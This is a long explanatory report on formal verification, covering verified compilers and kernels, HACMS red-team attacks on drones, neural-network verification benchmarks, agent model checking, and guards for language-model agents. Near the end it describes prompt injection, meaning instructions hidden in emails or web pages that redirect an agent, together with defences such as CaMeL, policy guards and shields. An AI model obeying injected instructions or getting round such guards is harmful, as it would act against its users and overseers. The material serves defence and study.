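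Fisher and colleagues explain that CompCert's bugs were in its front end, which its developers hadn't verified at the time, and in its model of the hardware. The proof assumed both were correct. In the verified middle part, the tests found none of the faults they had found in every other compiler, even after about six years of processor time. CompCert's developers later fixed and verified the front end.

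The comparison slightly favours CompCert, which optimises programs less aggressively than compilers such as GCC and so has fewer opportunities to make mistakes. Programs it compiles run about 12 per cent slower than GCC's at a common optimisation setting. Still, years of use by large numbers of programmers hadn't removed the other compilers' faults.

### Attacks on a quadcopter and a helicopter

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme tested whether verified software could withstand attacks. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, hired professional hackers as a "Red Team". The hackers received all the source code and design documents and had six weeks for each attempt, but they were not allowed physical access. The programme assumed that the hardware was correct.

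At the start, the Red Team made an ordinary quadcopter ignore its operator in flight, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter itself. The HACMS researchers rewrote most of the software in languages designed to prevent memory errors. They proved that the quadcopter discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. The Red Team then failed to break in.

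This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proofs, because the original quadcopter had no security and even unverified authentication would have made the attack harder. In the second trial, which was a more specific test, the researchers installed seL4 on the mission computers of the quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. seL4 divided each computer into two partitions, one for the critical software and the other for Linux and an unverified application that processed camera images.

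The researchers gave the Red Team full control of the Linux partition, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. In six weeks the team couldn't get out of this partition or disrupt the flight of either aircraft. During one quadcopter flight, the team attacked from inside the partition and destroyed the camera application, but everything needed for flying kept working. A safety pilot on the helicopter noticed no difference in how it handled with the new software.

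In the last phase, the researchers added a verified guard that overrides other commands to keep the helicopter within a set area. seL4 protects this guard from tampering. In the final demonstration, neither malware installed by a maintenance worker nor malware preinstalled on a camera module could take the helicopter out of that area.

The trials show that the isolation proved for seL4 held on real aircraft against skilled attackers who knew the design. The helicopter remained protected even though nobody had verified Linux or the camera application. But a failed attack is only a test, and another team with more time might have found a way in through the hardware or some other route outside the proofs.

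### Which programs people chose to verify

The teams picked programs that were small and worth the effort. Klein and colleagues call seL4's 10,000 lines "still not a very large code artefact", and in 2017 Fisher and colleagues estimated that hand-guided proof could reach programs of around 100,000 lines. The teams also wrote most of these programs with the proof in mind. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* describes design choices the team made to keep the verification tractable. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code, because the verifiers then have to work out from the program what its programmers intended.

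Teams that give up on a proof also rarely publish how much work they put in. The published figures so far probably understate the effort needed to verify an arbitrary program of the same size, and they can't be used to estimate the effort for a program whose intended behaviour nobody can write down.

The camera application on the HACMS aircraft is the closest of these cases to a learned component. The researchers limited what it could do to the rest of the system, which guarantees that it can't take over the flight controls even if it is compromised. They didn't specify what it should recognise in an image, so the proofs still hold if it mistakes a person for a tree.

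## Measurements on neural networks

The HACMS proofs did not cover what the camera application recognises, but other researchers do verify image-recognition networks. They choose a region of possible inputs and prove that the network's output satisfies a condition for every input in it.

The most common condition is local robustness. Given an input x₀ and a small number ε, the network must assign every input within distance ε of x₀ to the same class as x₀:

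‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε implies class(x) = class(x₀)

For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single colour value. If ε = 1/255, each colour value of an ordinary digital image may move up or down by one step. Even for a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, this allows up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, different images.

Proving that a network is robust near given inputs doesn't prove that it behaves safely. A network that labels every image "tree" is perfectly robust. If a network mistakes a person for a tree in the original photograph, a proof of robustness shows that it makes the same mistake on every nearby image. The proof also doesn't cover a photograph of the same person taken a second later, because a small movement of the camera can change many colour values by far more than 1/255.

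### How tools bound a network's output

Suppose a small network turns two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, into a speed for a warehouse robot. Each reading lies between −1 and 1, and the network has two ReLU neurons, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

speed = h₁ + h₂

The speed must never exceed 2.5. The actual maximum is 2, so the requirement holds, but a tool has to prove it.

Interval bound propagation passes the lowest and highest possible values through the network one layer at a time. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same range applies to h₂, so the method bounds the speed between 0 and 4, which doesn't prove the requirement. The upper bound is too high because h₁ reaches 2 only if x₂ = 1, while h₂ reaches 2 only if x₂ = −1. The intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x₂.

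This error grows with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates this with the same sum and difference, without the ReLUs. If another layer adds x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, the result is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4. After ten layers that each replace two numbers with their sum and difference, the true range is −32 to 32, but the interval is −1,024 to 1,024. After twenty layers, the interval is 1,024 times as wide as the true range.

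Linear relaxation reduces the error by expressing each bound as a formula in the network's inputs. If a neuron's input z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output is at most

u(z − l)/(u − l)

This is the straight line between the neuron's outputs at l and u. In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. Adding the two formulas cancels x₂ and leaves speed ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. This bound is closer to the true maximum than 4, but still above 2.5.

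Both methods are sound but incomplete. Branch-and-bound makes them complete by splitting the problem into cases. If h₁'s neuron is off, the speed equals h₂, which is at most 2. If it is on, h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂, but the relaxation of h₂ still allows a speed of 3, so the tool also splits on h₂'s neuron. The speed is then 2x₁ if both neurons are on and x₁ + x₂ if only h₁'s is on. It is at most 2 in every case, which completes the proof.

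A tool only has to split neurons whose input can be either positive or negative within the region, so it doesn't always have to check every on-off pattern. Researchers call the other neurons stable. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.4 and 0.4, both neurons in the example are always on, so the tool doesn't have to split any cases. Smaller regions tend to leave more neurons stable, so a large network with a small region can be easier to verify than a small network with a large one.

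### From 300 neurons to 138 million parameters

In 2017 Katz and colleagues published Reluplex along with their proof of NP-completeness. Reluplex extends a standard algorithm for linear inequalities to ReLU neurons, and splits a neuron into cases only when other steps haven't settled it. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs that describe the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft. One requirement is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This requirement goes beyond local robustness because it covers a whole type of encounter. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

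The annual competition for network verifiers still uses the ACAS Xu networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools solved all 186 tasks on these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per task. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, often needed about two seconds. It combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound and runs thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU).

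Across the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, or 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows its results on selected benchmarks, in order of network size.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Average time limit | Tasks | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (drone control) | 275 | About 30 s | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
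| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| ViT (images, transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 18 | 0 |

A count of solved tasks can include failures found as well as properties proved. For the traffic sign networks, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and all 36 tasks that α,β-CROWN solved were cases in which a small change to the image made the network fail. As in the other competitions, the choice of tasks also affects the percentages. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, excludes images for which a basic version of linear relaxation could prove robustness.

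Transformers are harder to verify for their size. The ViT networks have less than a thousandth of VGGNet16's parameters, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 tasks unsolved. Transformers multiply computed quantities together and apply functions that are harder to bound tightly with straight lines than a ReLU is. The benchmark's networks were already simplified, with only two or three layers and a simpler normalisation step than the original. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 tasks. But the benchmark's creators had removed most tasks with known violations, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. On other benchmarks, ACT incurred ten penalties for wrong results or missing counterexamples.

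Unlike the hardware competition, VNN-COMP doesn't yet require a certificate for each proof. The organisers usually detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. They penalised α,β-CROWN once and fourth-placed NeuralSAT 94 times. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 tasks in the main track without a penalty. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

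### Why parameter count misleads

PyRAT, which came third, proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGGNet16 but none for LSNC-ReLU, whose network has only 275 parameters. The input region and the property made the much smaller network harder to verify. The VGGNet16 tasks concern small changes to one image, sometimes to a single pixel. The LSNC-ReLU tasks concern whether a learned controller steers a simulated drone back to a stable position, and each one covers a ring-shaped set of the drone's possible states.

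Two networks can compute the same function, yet one can be harder to verify than the other. The competition's Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable, without changing any output. A network built as in a worst-case hardness proof may still be easy to verify when it is small. Another benchmark uses nearly the same translation from 3-SAT as the NP-hardness proof, and four tools solved all 100 of its tasks, which came from random formulas with up to 100 variables.

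Training also makes a large difference. Certified training rewards a network for tight bounds as well as correct answers. Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained this way. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN can also prove robustness. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network had an accuracy of 83.5 per cent and a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent for ε = 2/255. A wider version was more accurate, at 85.4 per cent, but its certified accuracy was only 60.3 per cent. The share of images on which the tool ran out of time rose from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent, even with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

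For ε = 8/255, the narrower architecture had an accuracy of 57.2 per cent and a certified accuracy of 35.5 per cent. Networks trained without regard to verification classify well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. So far, developers have had to give up a good deal of accuracy to make a network easier to verify.

### More processors, new architectures and reused proofs

Verification tools often run out of GPU memory because they have to store the network's weights and the formulas for its bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split both the weights and the bound calculations between two GPUs, which cut peak memory use on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But to avoid constant communication between the GPUs, they had to use interval bounds inside the divided parts. The results matched the undivided calculation almost exactly for a two-layer network, but for a six-layer network the bounds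 were off by up to 792, which makes them useless for most purposes.

When the researchers divided only the stored weights, the bounds didn't change and peak memory fell by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. But during branch-and-bound, adjustable slopes for each neuron take up most of the memory, and this method doesn't divide them. The test also used only two GPUs, too few to show how far the approach can scale. More memory lets a tool load a larger network, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases the tool may have to split.

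*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) extends verification to video classifiers, graph networks that model power grids, and errors in a network's own weights. In one test, each weight in a single layer could change by up to 0.2 per cent of the layer's range, about the error from rounding it to eight bits. NNV3 proved that 69 of 100 images of handwritten digits would keep their class, while an older method proved this for 13. The paper describes its experiments as feasibility demonstrations. For networks too large for exact analysis, NNV3 can sample inputs and give a probabilistic guarantee, which is weaker than exhaustive verification.

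Tools could also save time by reusing earlier proofs. Once a tool has proved that a whole range of values at some layer leads to the right answer, it can stop early on any later task whose values at that layer fall within the range. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) examines when this works, using networks with seven layers of 200 neurons. A reusable range has to include every neuron that is unstable in any of the tasks it covers. If the tasks make different neurons unstable, the range becomes too broad to prove anything. The paper's tool reuses proofs only where it predicts this will help. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the previous reuse method, which doesn't change which networks can be verified.

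### Rounding errors in deployed networks

Most network verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds after each operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as its input grows. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives a smaller output, 0.93749994. A proof that the exact function never decreases would therefore not hold for the program. Attacks have used such discrepancies to defeat the guarantees of existing network verifiers.

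One response is to verify the program itself with tools like those in SV-COMP. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which has 912 verification tasks with known answers, all on C code. The code ranges from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the tasks and an incorrect one on 3 per cent. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time, and supplying them with code for the mathematical functions barely helped.

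The 138 million parameters of VGGNet16 are therefore a record for an idealised network, and verifiers that reason about the deployed code are still limited to much smaller networks. Some network verifiers allow for rounding. PyRAT's bounds, for example, include rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers. But allowing for rounding doesn't show that the program implements the network correctly.

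### Proofs of overall performance

Local robustness has to be proved separately around each input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead proved how often a network is right over all its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters.

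There are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could run each network on all of them. The average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. This brute-force proof takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and each number added to the input would multiply the cases by 64. Four numbers was the longest input they could feasibly check this way.

Working out how the networks perform the task, an approach called mechanistic interpretability, can lead to shorter proofs. The attention head gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies the number with the most weight to the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can therefore check only sequences with at most three different numbers and assume the least favourable order.

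That proof needs about 34 million operations, about four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent. An even shorter proof needs about two million operations but guarantees only 70.2 per cent, or 34.9 per cent without one technical refinement. The networks are the same in every case, so the drop in guaranteed accuracy comes entirely from the proofs.

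The bounds become looser because the researchers' explanation of the network is incomplete. The unexplained parts look like small random noise, but a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. As with interval bounds, these worst-case errors grow from one component to the next, which Gross and colleagues identify as a key challenge for the method.

Later work has tried to scale it up. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues that used a more detailed explanation to get a tighter bound from a proof of the same length. But in both studies, people had to write a new proof for each model and task. The 2026 paper shows how to derive one automatically from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all layers with a shared list of features. The researchers tried this on a 33-million-parameter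 language model that writes simple stories. They obtained meaningful bounds for individual layers of one type, but the errors added up and made the bound for the whole model vacuous.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead changes the model to make it easier to verify. In a model the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, the researchers removed the normalisation steps and replaced some attention heads with short programs. They could then verify a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks, for a set of 1,280 prompts. They state that they don't aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end.

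### The distance to frontier language models

Developers of the leading closed models don't publish parameter counts, but Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2 already had about a trillion parameters in 2025. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and more than 100 million times as many as the transformers of Gross and colleagues.

Closing that gap in size wouldn't be enough, as an experiment on GPT-2 shows. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) computed bounds for its smallest version, which has 124 million parameters. A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. They let these numbers vary slightly and asked, for example, whether an attention head would still give the most weight to the same token. The largest changes they used on GPT-2 were, by their calibration, only about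 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token, so the bounds cover no text other than the original prompt.

The method's bounds for several layers depend on an error term that is estimated from samples and then increased by a safety factor, so they are not strict proofs. On a version of the model with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1 per cent of cases as stable and took about 45 minutes per sample. Random sampling and targeted attacks found no violation in 90.9 per cent of cases, so many of the uncertified cases may well have been stable.

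A guarantee that a model behaves safely would have to cover every prompt it might receive. It would also need a formal definition of harmful output, which is much harder to write than a requirement that a classifier's predicted class stay the same. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that certification research on transformers has focused on adversarial robustness. It instead develops bounds on the probability of rare unsafe behaviour. Such bounds would be useful but would still allow some unsafe answers.

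The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP tests something closer to a requirement on conduct. One of its two networks is meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, so that the chatbot can answer truthfully. The other does the same for medical queries. A language model first turns the question into an embedding, which the benchmark reduces to 30 numbers. The benchmark then draws a box around the results for several rewordings of the question, and the network has to classify every point in the box correctly. Across the two networks, α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these properties and refuted 662, although some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any actual sentence. A proof covers only rewordings that fall inside the box, and it applies to a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, not to the language model that produced the embedding.

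## Trials on whole agents

A robustness proof covers one decision at a time, but an agent makes many in a row, so a verifier has to check the agent together with a model of its environment. Researchers have exhaustively verified models of many agents that follow explicit rules, and small neural controllers over short periods. Nobody has exhaustively verified the open-ended behavior of a language model, although parts of the software around it could be verified this way.

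### What agents know and can achieve

Some model checkers can verify what agents know and could achieve, as well as what happens to them. An agent counts as knowing a fact if the fact holds in every reachable state that looks the same to that agent. *MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2017) describes a model checker of this kind, which represents sets of states with BDDs.

One test of MCMAS used a protocol in which cryptographers at a dinner find out whether one of them paid the bill, without revealing who. MCMAS took 14 seconds to prove that, in a group of 60, the first cryptographer can't identify another who paid. For 250 cryptographers, it took 51 minutes to check a requirement that didn't involve what they know.

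Other systems were much harder to verify. MCMAS took nearly two hours for a puzzle in which 25 prisoners coordinate through a single light switch. A card game took nine minutes with 12 cards and five hours with 14, and exceeded the 24-hour limit with 16. Yet Lomuscio and colleagues had no difficulty with some models of business services that had up to 10¹² states. So neither the number of agents nor the number of states predicts running time well.

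A demanding requirement can make even a tiny system hard to verify. *ATL\*AS* (2025) tests whether each of several processes that share a resource has a strategy to avoid waiting forever. With six processes, the model has only 257 states, but an extension of MCMAS took 17 hours to check it. The paper's new tool took 21 seconds because it translates the requirement into a smaller automaton and solves the resulting game with a better algorithm.

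The new tool also analysed a simulated attack on five servers protected by two defenders. It handled models with more than a million states in under an hour, and calculated the smallest budget with which the defenders could always stop the attacker from keeping control of a server. Real defenders see only part of what an attacker does, which makes the exact problem undecidable. The model instead used fixed rules to limit the defenders' actions according to what they had observed.

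### Agents that follow written rules

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores its beliefs and goals explicitly and chooses plans by written rules. A warehouse robot might have the rule "if you believe your battery is low, go to the charger". Because the beliefs and goals are ordinary program variables, a model checker can verify how the agent uses them.

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) verifies an agent by exploring every possible run of its actual program. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that this happens before deployment, so it doesn't slow the agent down. The paper's example is a proof that a robot will eventually believe it has reached its destination. A broken position sensor could make that belief false, and the proof would still hold.

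Checking an agent's actual program takes a lot of time. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) cites an earlier comparison in which AJPF took nine hours to check a property on the program itself, while the model checker SPIN took 65 seconds on a translated model. SPIN's result holds for the agent only if the translation is faithful.

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) combines the two approaches for vehicles driving in a convoy. AJPF took about 12 hours to verify an agent's program, proving among other things that a vehicle never starts changing lanes to join the convoy unless it believes the leader has agreed. Verifying the whole convoy this way was infeasible because AJPF has to check every combination of messages and beliefs.

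The researchers therefore built a simpler model by hand, with a leader and three other vehicles, and verified it in under three seconds with the model checker Uppaal. This model includes time, and the verification showed that joining always takes between 50 and 90 seconds if the assumed durations of the individual manoeuvres are correct. The agent's program left out two procedures for dealing with communication delays. When the researchers added them, AJPF could no longer verify any property.

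Yang and Holvoet verified three real warehouse robots that compete for permission to enter locations, much like the robots in the first section. With one delivery per robot, the smallest model had 1,799 states and took about a minute and a half. With three deliveries each, a model had 45,743 states and took more than seven hours, which is 288 times as long for 25 times as many states. Generating the model from the robots' rules took 94 per cent of the seven hours.

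They also split this largest case into 11 smaller ones, such as every combination of one delivery per robot, and checked them all in 25 minutes. This is a quick way to find errors, but a clean result doesn't prove that the robots can complete the full list of deliveries safely. The invariant about claims on cells would cover collisions for any number of deliveries.

### Neural controllers over several steps

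When a neural network chooses an agent's actions, there are no explicit rules to inspect, so a verifier has to bound the network's output for a set of possible situations, work out which situations those actions could lead to, and repeat the calculation for that new set.

Akintunde and colleagues did this without approximation for VerticalCAS, a system that advises a pilot every second whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It consists of nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. In the test, the other aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below, and the pilot's own aircraft is descending towards it. The two must be more than 100 feet apart vertically after a given number of seconds.

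The pilot may respond to most advice with one of three accelerations, so the number of cases triples with each one-second step, reaching 729 after six. With an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, the fastest method proved the requirement in 0.6 seconds for one step and 797 seconds for six. A method that combined all the cases into one large problem exceeded the two-hour limit for four or more steps. With a descent of 22.5 feet per second, the tool found that the aircraft could come within 98 feet of each other after three seconds.

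The encounter lasts 25 seconds, and each additional second checked had roughly quadrupled the fastest method's running time. The group later computed tighter bounds on the variables and extended the checks to ten steps. The proofs cover only the three accelerations in the model, but a real pilot could choose any value in between.

### How errors build up

Most tools for verifying agents over longer periods use over-approximation, a form of abstraction. After each step, they compute a set that contains every state the agent can reach, and usually some it can't.

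Suppose a warehouse robot has drifted x centimetres from the middle of its lane, where x lies between −1 and 1, and a network steers it by −0.5x. The new drift is x − 0.5x = 0.5x, so the drift halves at every step. A tool that bounds the network separately records only that the correction lies between −0.5 and 0.5. It adds this range to the original one to get a new drift between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, its bound has grown to 58 centimetres, while the actual drift is at most a thousandth of a centimetre.

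Better tools keep a formula that connects the correction to the drift x, such as −0.5x with an error of at most 0.1. The new drift is at most half the old one plus 0.1, so the bound shrinks. But a simple formula fits a network less well over a wider range of states. If the computed set becomes too wide, the error margin grows, which makes the next set wider still. The bounds can then become useless even though the robot is stable.

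The annual ARCH-COMP competition tests such tools on neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 benchmarks, whose networks all have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The table gives the results for some of the benchmarks.

| Task | State variables | Hidden neurons | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 100 | 50 | Proved by all four tools, in 0.1–3.2 s |
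| Unicycle reaching a target | 4 | 500 | 50 | Proved by three tools, in 7–11 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 30 | Proved by two tools, in 135 s and 412 s |
| Same robot task, training for robustness | 4 | 128 | 30 | Proved by all four tools, in 2–33 s |
| Quadcopter reaching a set height | 12 | 192 | 50 | Proved by two tools, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | Not proved by any tool |

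The docking task has only four state variables, but its speed limit depends on the distance between the spacecraft, which makes the requirement nonlinear. The controller appeared stable in simulations, but the set of reachable states computed by the tool CORA grew uncontrollably. Another tool, JuliaReach, could prove the requirement when the range of starting velocities was half as wide.

Frequent decisions also make verification harder. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA completed a proof only after the range of each starting variable was reduced to 40 per cent of its original size.

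Tools can reduce the error by splitting the starting set into smaller boxes and checking each one. CROWN-Reach, which builds on the network verifier α,β-CROWN, used 1,024 boxes for the quadcopter. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables split. Halving the range of each of the quadcopter's 12 variables would give 4,096 boxes, and dividing each range into ten parts would give a trillion.

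For the robot that avoids an obstacle, CORA verified the controller trained for robustness about 180 times faster than the ordinary controller, although both networks were the same size.

The competition also reused the VerticalCAS encounter from the experiment by Akintunde and colleagues. CORA took about a tenth of a second to check ten steps from a descent of 19.5 feet per second. The progress may be smaller than that time suggests, because CORA checked only one of the pilot's possible accelerations at each step, the one that brought the aircraft closest together. An acceleration that looks less dangerous at first could lead to different advice later, so the result doesn't cover all the pilot's choices.

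The tools solved essentially the same set of tasks as in 2025. JuliaReach became faster, for example cutting its time on a double pendulum from 40 to 14 minutes. Sasaki and colleagues call for larger networks and more complicated surroundings in future editions.

### Certificates for unlimited time

A certificate can prove safety without following the agent step by step. Suppose a network verifier has proved that the drifting robot's correction is always within 0.1 of −0.5x when its drift x is between −1 and 1. Each correction then reduces a drift of at most 1 centimetre to at most 0.6 centimetres, so the robot never drifts by more than 1 centimetre, however long it drives.

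Control engineers express such an invariant as a barrier function B. B must be at most zero in every initial state and positive in every unsafe state, and no step may lead from a state where B is at most zero to one where B is positive. Here, B(x) = |x| − 1 works if the robot starts with a drift of at most 1 centimetre and larger drifts are unsafe.

The Lyapunov function |x|, the size of the drift, shows that the robot also returns towards the middle of its lane. Each step halves the drift and adds a network error of at most 0.1 centimetres, so |x| falls whenever the drift is above 0.2 centimetres. Closer to the middle, the error may keep the drift from shrinking further.

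For more complicated systems, a second neural network can serve as the certificate. Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao showed in 2019 how to train it together with the controller. A verifier searches for states where the certificate's conditions fail, and training continues on those states until the verifier proves that none remain.

The check covers only one step, but it must hold throughout the region where the certificate applies, which is usually much larger than a starting set in ARCH-COMP. The region's size limits how many state variables the check can handle. In 2024 Lujie Yang, Hongkai Dai and colleagues verified a neural controller and its Lyapunov function for a simulated drone with six state variables that moves in a vertical plane. The drone-control tasks in the network competition described earlier are checks of this kind.

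Researchers have trained certificates for much larger groups of agents without verifying the certificates in every state. In 2021, Zengyi Qin and colleagues used learned barrier functions to guide up to 1,024 simulated agents. Their tests of how often the agents stayed safe provide useful evidence.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent consists of a model and a program around it. The model reads text and proposes actions, while the program controls which tools the model may use and carries out its requests. Verifying the model's behavior runs into the problems of size and specification described earlier, but verifying the program is an ordinary software problem whose difficulty doesn't depend on the model's size.

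*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes two ways to apply model checking to LLM agents. A tool can build a transition system from a plan the model has written and check that system before the agent carries out the plan. This check does not cover what the agent will do if it departs from the plan. Alternatively, an engineer can define the transition system in advance and treat the model as a component that may return any answer. The same abstraction allowed a robot's network to request any neighbouring cell at any time.

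Suppose an agent prepares payments, and a person has to approve each one. The program records whether a payment has been drafted, approved and sent. The model may call any tool in any order, but the program blocks any payment that hasn't been approved. A model checker would still find a fault if the agent can edit a payment after approval, because the agent could then change the recipient and send the money. If every edit cancels the approval, this can't happen, however large the model is.

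*Agentproof* (2026) applies this kind of advance checking to workflow graphs, which specify the order in which an agent's components run. Such a check can't determine whether the person approved a fraudulent invoice because the model's summary was misleading.

Other systems restrict the flow of information. An agent that reads emails or web pages may encounter a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in that material. CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in 2025, uses two language models to defend against this. One turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any outside material. The other extracts information from the material but can't call tools. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

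An injected instruction therefore can't add an action to the program, although it can still change the data the program handles. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 84 to 77 per cent on AgentDojo, a set of office and travel tasks with simulated attacks.

Policies often depend on judgements that software can get wrong, such as whether a message contains personal information. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on the probability that an agent violates a policy, taking such errors into account. It expresses policies in Datalog, a language of logical rules, and allows for any correlation between the errors.

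Correlated errors can make detectors much less effective in combination. If two detectors each miss 2 per cent of messages with personal information, and their errors are independent, both miss the same message only 0.04 per cent of the time. If they always fail on the same messages, the figure is 2 per cent, and a sound limit has to assume this worst case. In tests with agents that use a command line or other tools, the method balanced security and usefulness better than earlier ones. But its limit is only as reliable as the error rates used to calculate it. An attacker can look for messages that the detectors nearly always miss, and a rate measured on ordinary messages would then be far too low.

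*ProbGuard* (2025) predicts violations while an agent runs. It uses records of earlier runs to estimate how likely each step is to follow another, and a model checker then calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe. In one example, a household agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The calculated probability of staying safe is 0.86, below the required 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the model's prompt.

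The calculation covers every path in the estimated model, but the agent may do something that never occurred in the records, and ProbGuard doesn't update its estimates during operation. A language model can also ignore a warning in its prompt. The method may well prevent accidents, but it doesn't prove that the agent is safe.

### Guards that can overrule an agent

A guard gives a stronger guarantee if it can block an action instead of warning about it. But an action may be harmless in itself and still make later harm unavoidable. Suppose a warehouse robot is five cells from its charger and has enough charge for six moves. If it moves one cell further away, it will have five moves of charge left and six cells to cover, so it will run out of power before it reaches the charger.

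Shielding prevents this by working backwards from the unsafe states. It marks every state in which the robot has run out of power away from the charger. It then marks every state from which the robot can no longer avoid a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state and leaves all other choices to the network. Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer and colleagues introduced shields in 2015, and later work applied them to agents that learn by trial and error. Computing a shield requires searching the model, so it is subject to state explosion, but the model only has to include what matters for safety.

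In the simplex architecture, which Lui Sha developed for control systems, a simple backup controller takes over from a complicated one while it can still keep the system safe. The original version requires engineers to verify the backup in advance. Usama Mehmood, Stanley Bak and colleagues later proposed a black-box version in which neither controller needs a proof. At each step, a trusted guard checks a plan consisting of the proposed action followed by a backup manoeuvre. It allows the action only if the whole plan is safe, and otherwise continues with the last plan it approved.

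Suppose a robot is travelling at 2 metres per second, 3 metres from a wall. It makes a decision every half second, and its backup manoeuvre is to brake at 2 metres per second squared. The network proposes to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. During the next half second, the robot would cover 1.125 metres and reach 2.5 metres per second. Braking to a stop would then take another 1.5625 metres (2.5² divided by twice the braking rate). The total is about 2.69 metres, which is less than 3, so the guard allows the action.

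Half a second later, the wall is 1.875 metres away, and the network proposes to accelerate again. Accelerating would carry the robot another 1.375 metres, and it would then need 2.25 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall. The guard rejects the proposal and brakes as planned, and the robot stops about 31 centimetres from the wall.

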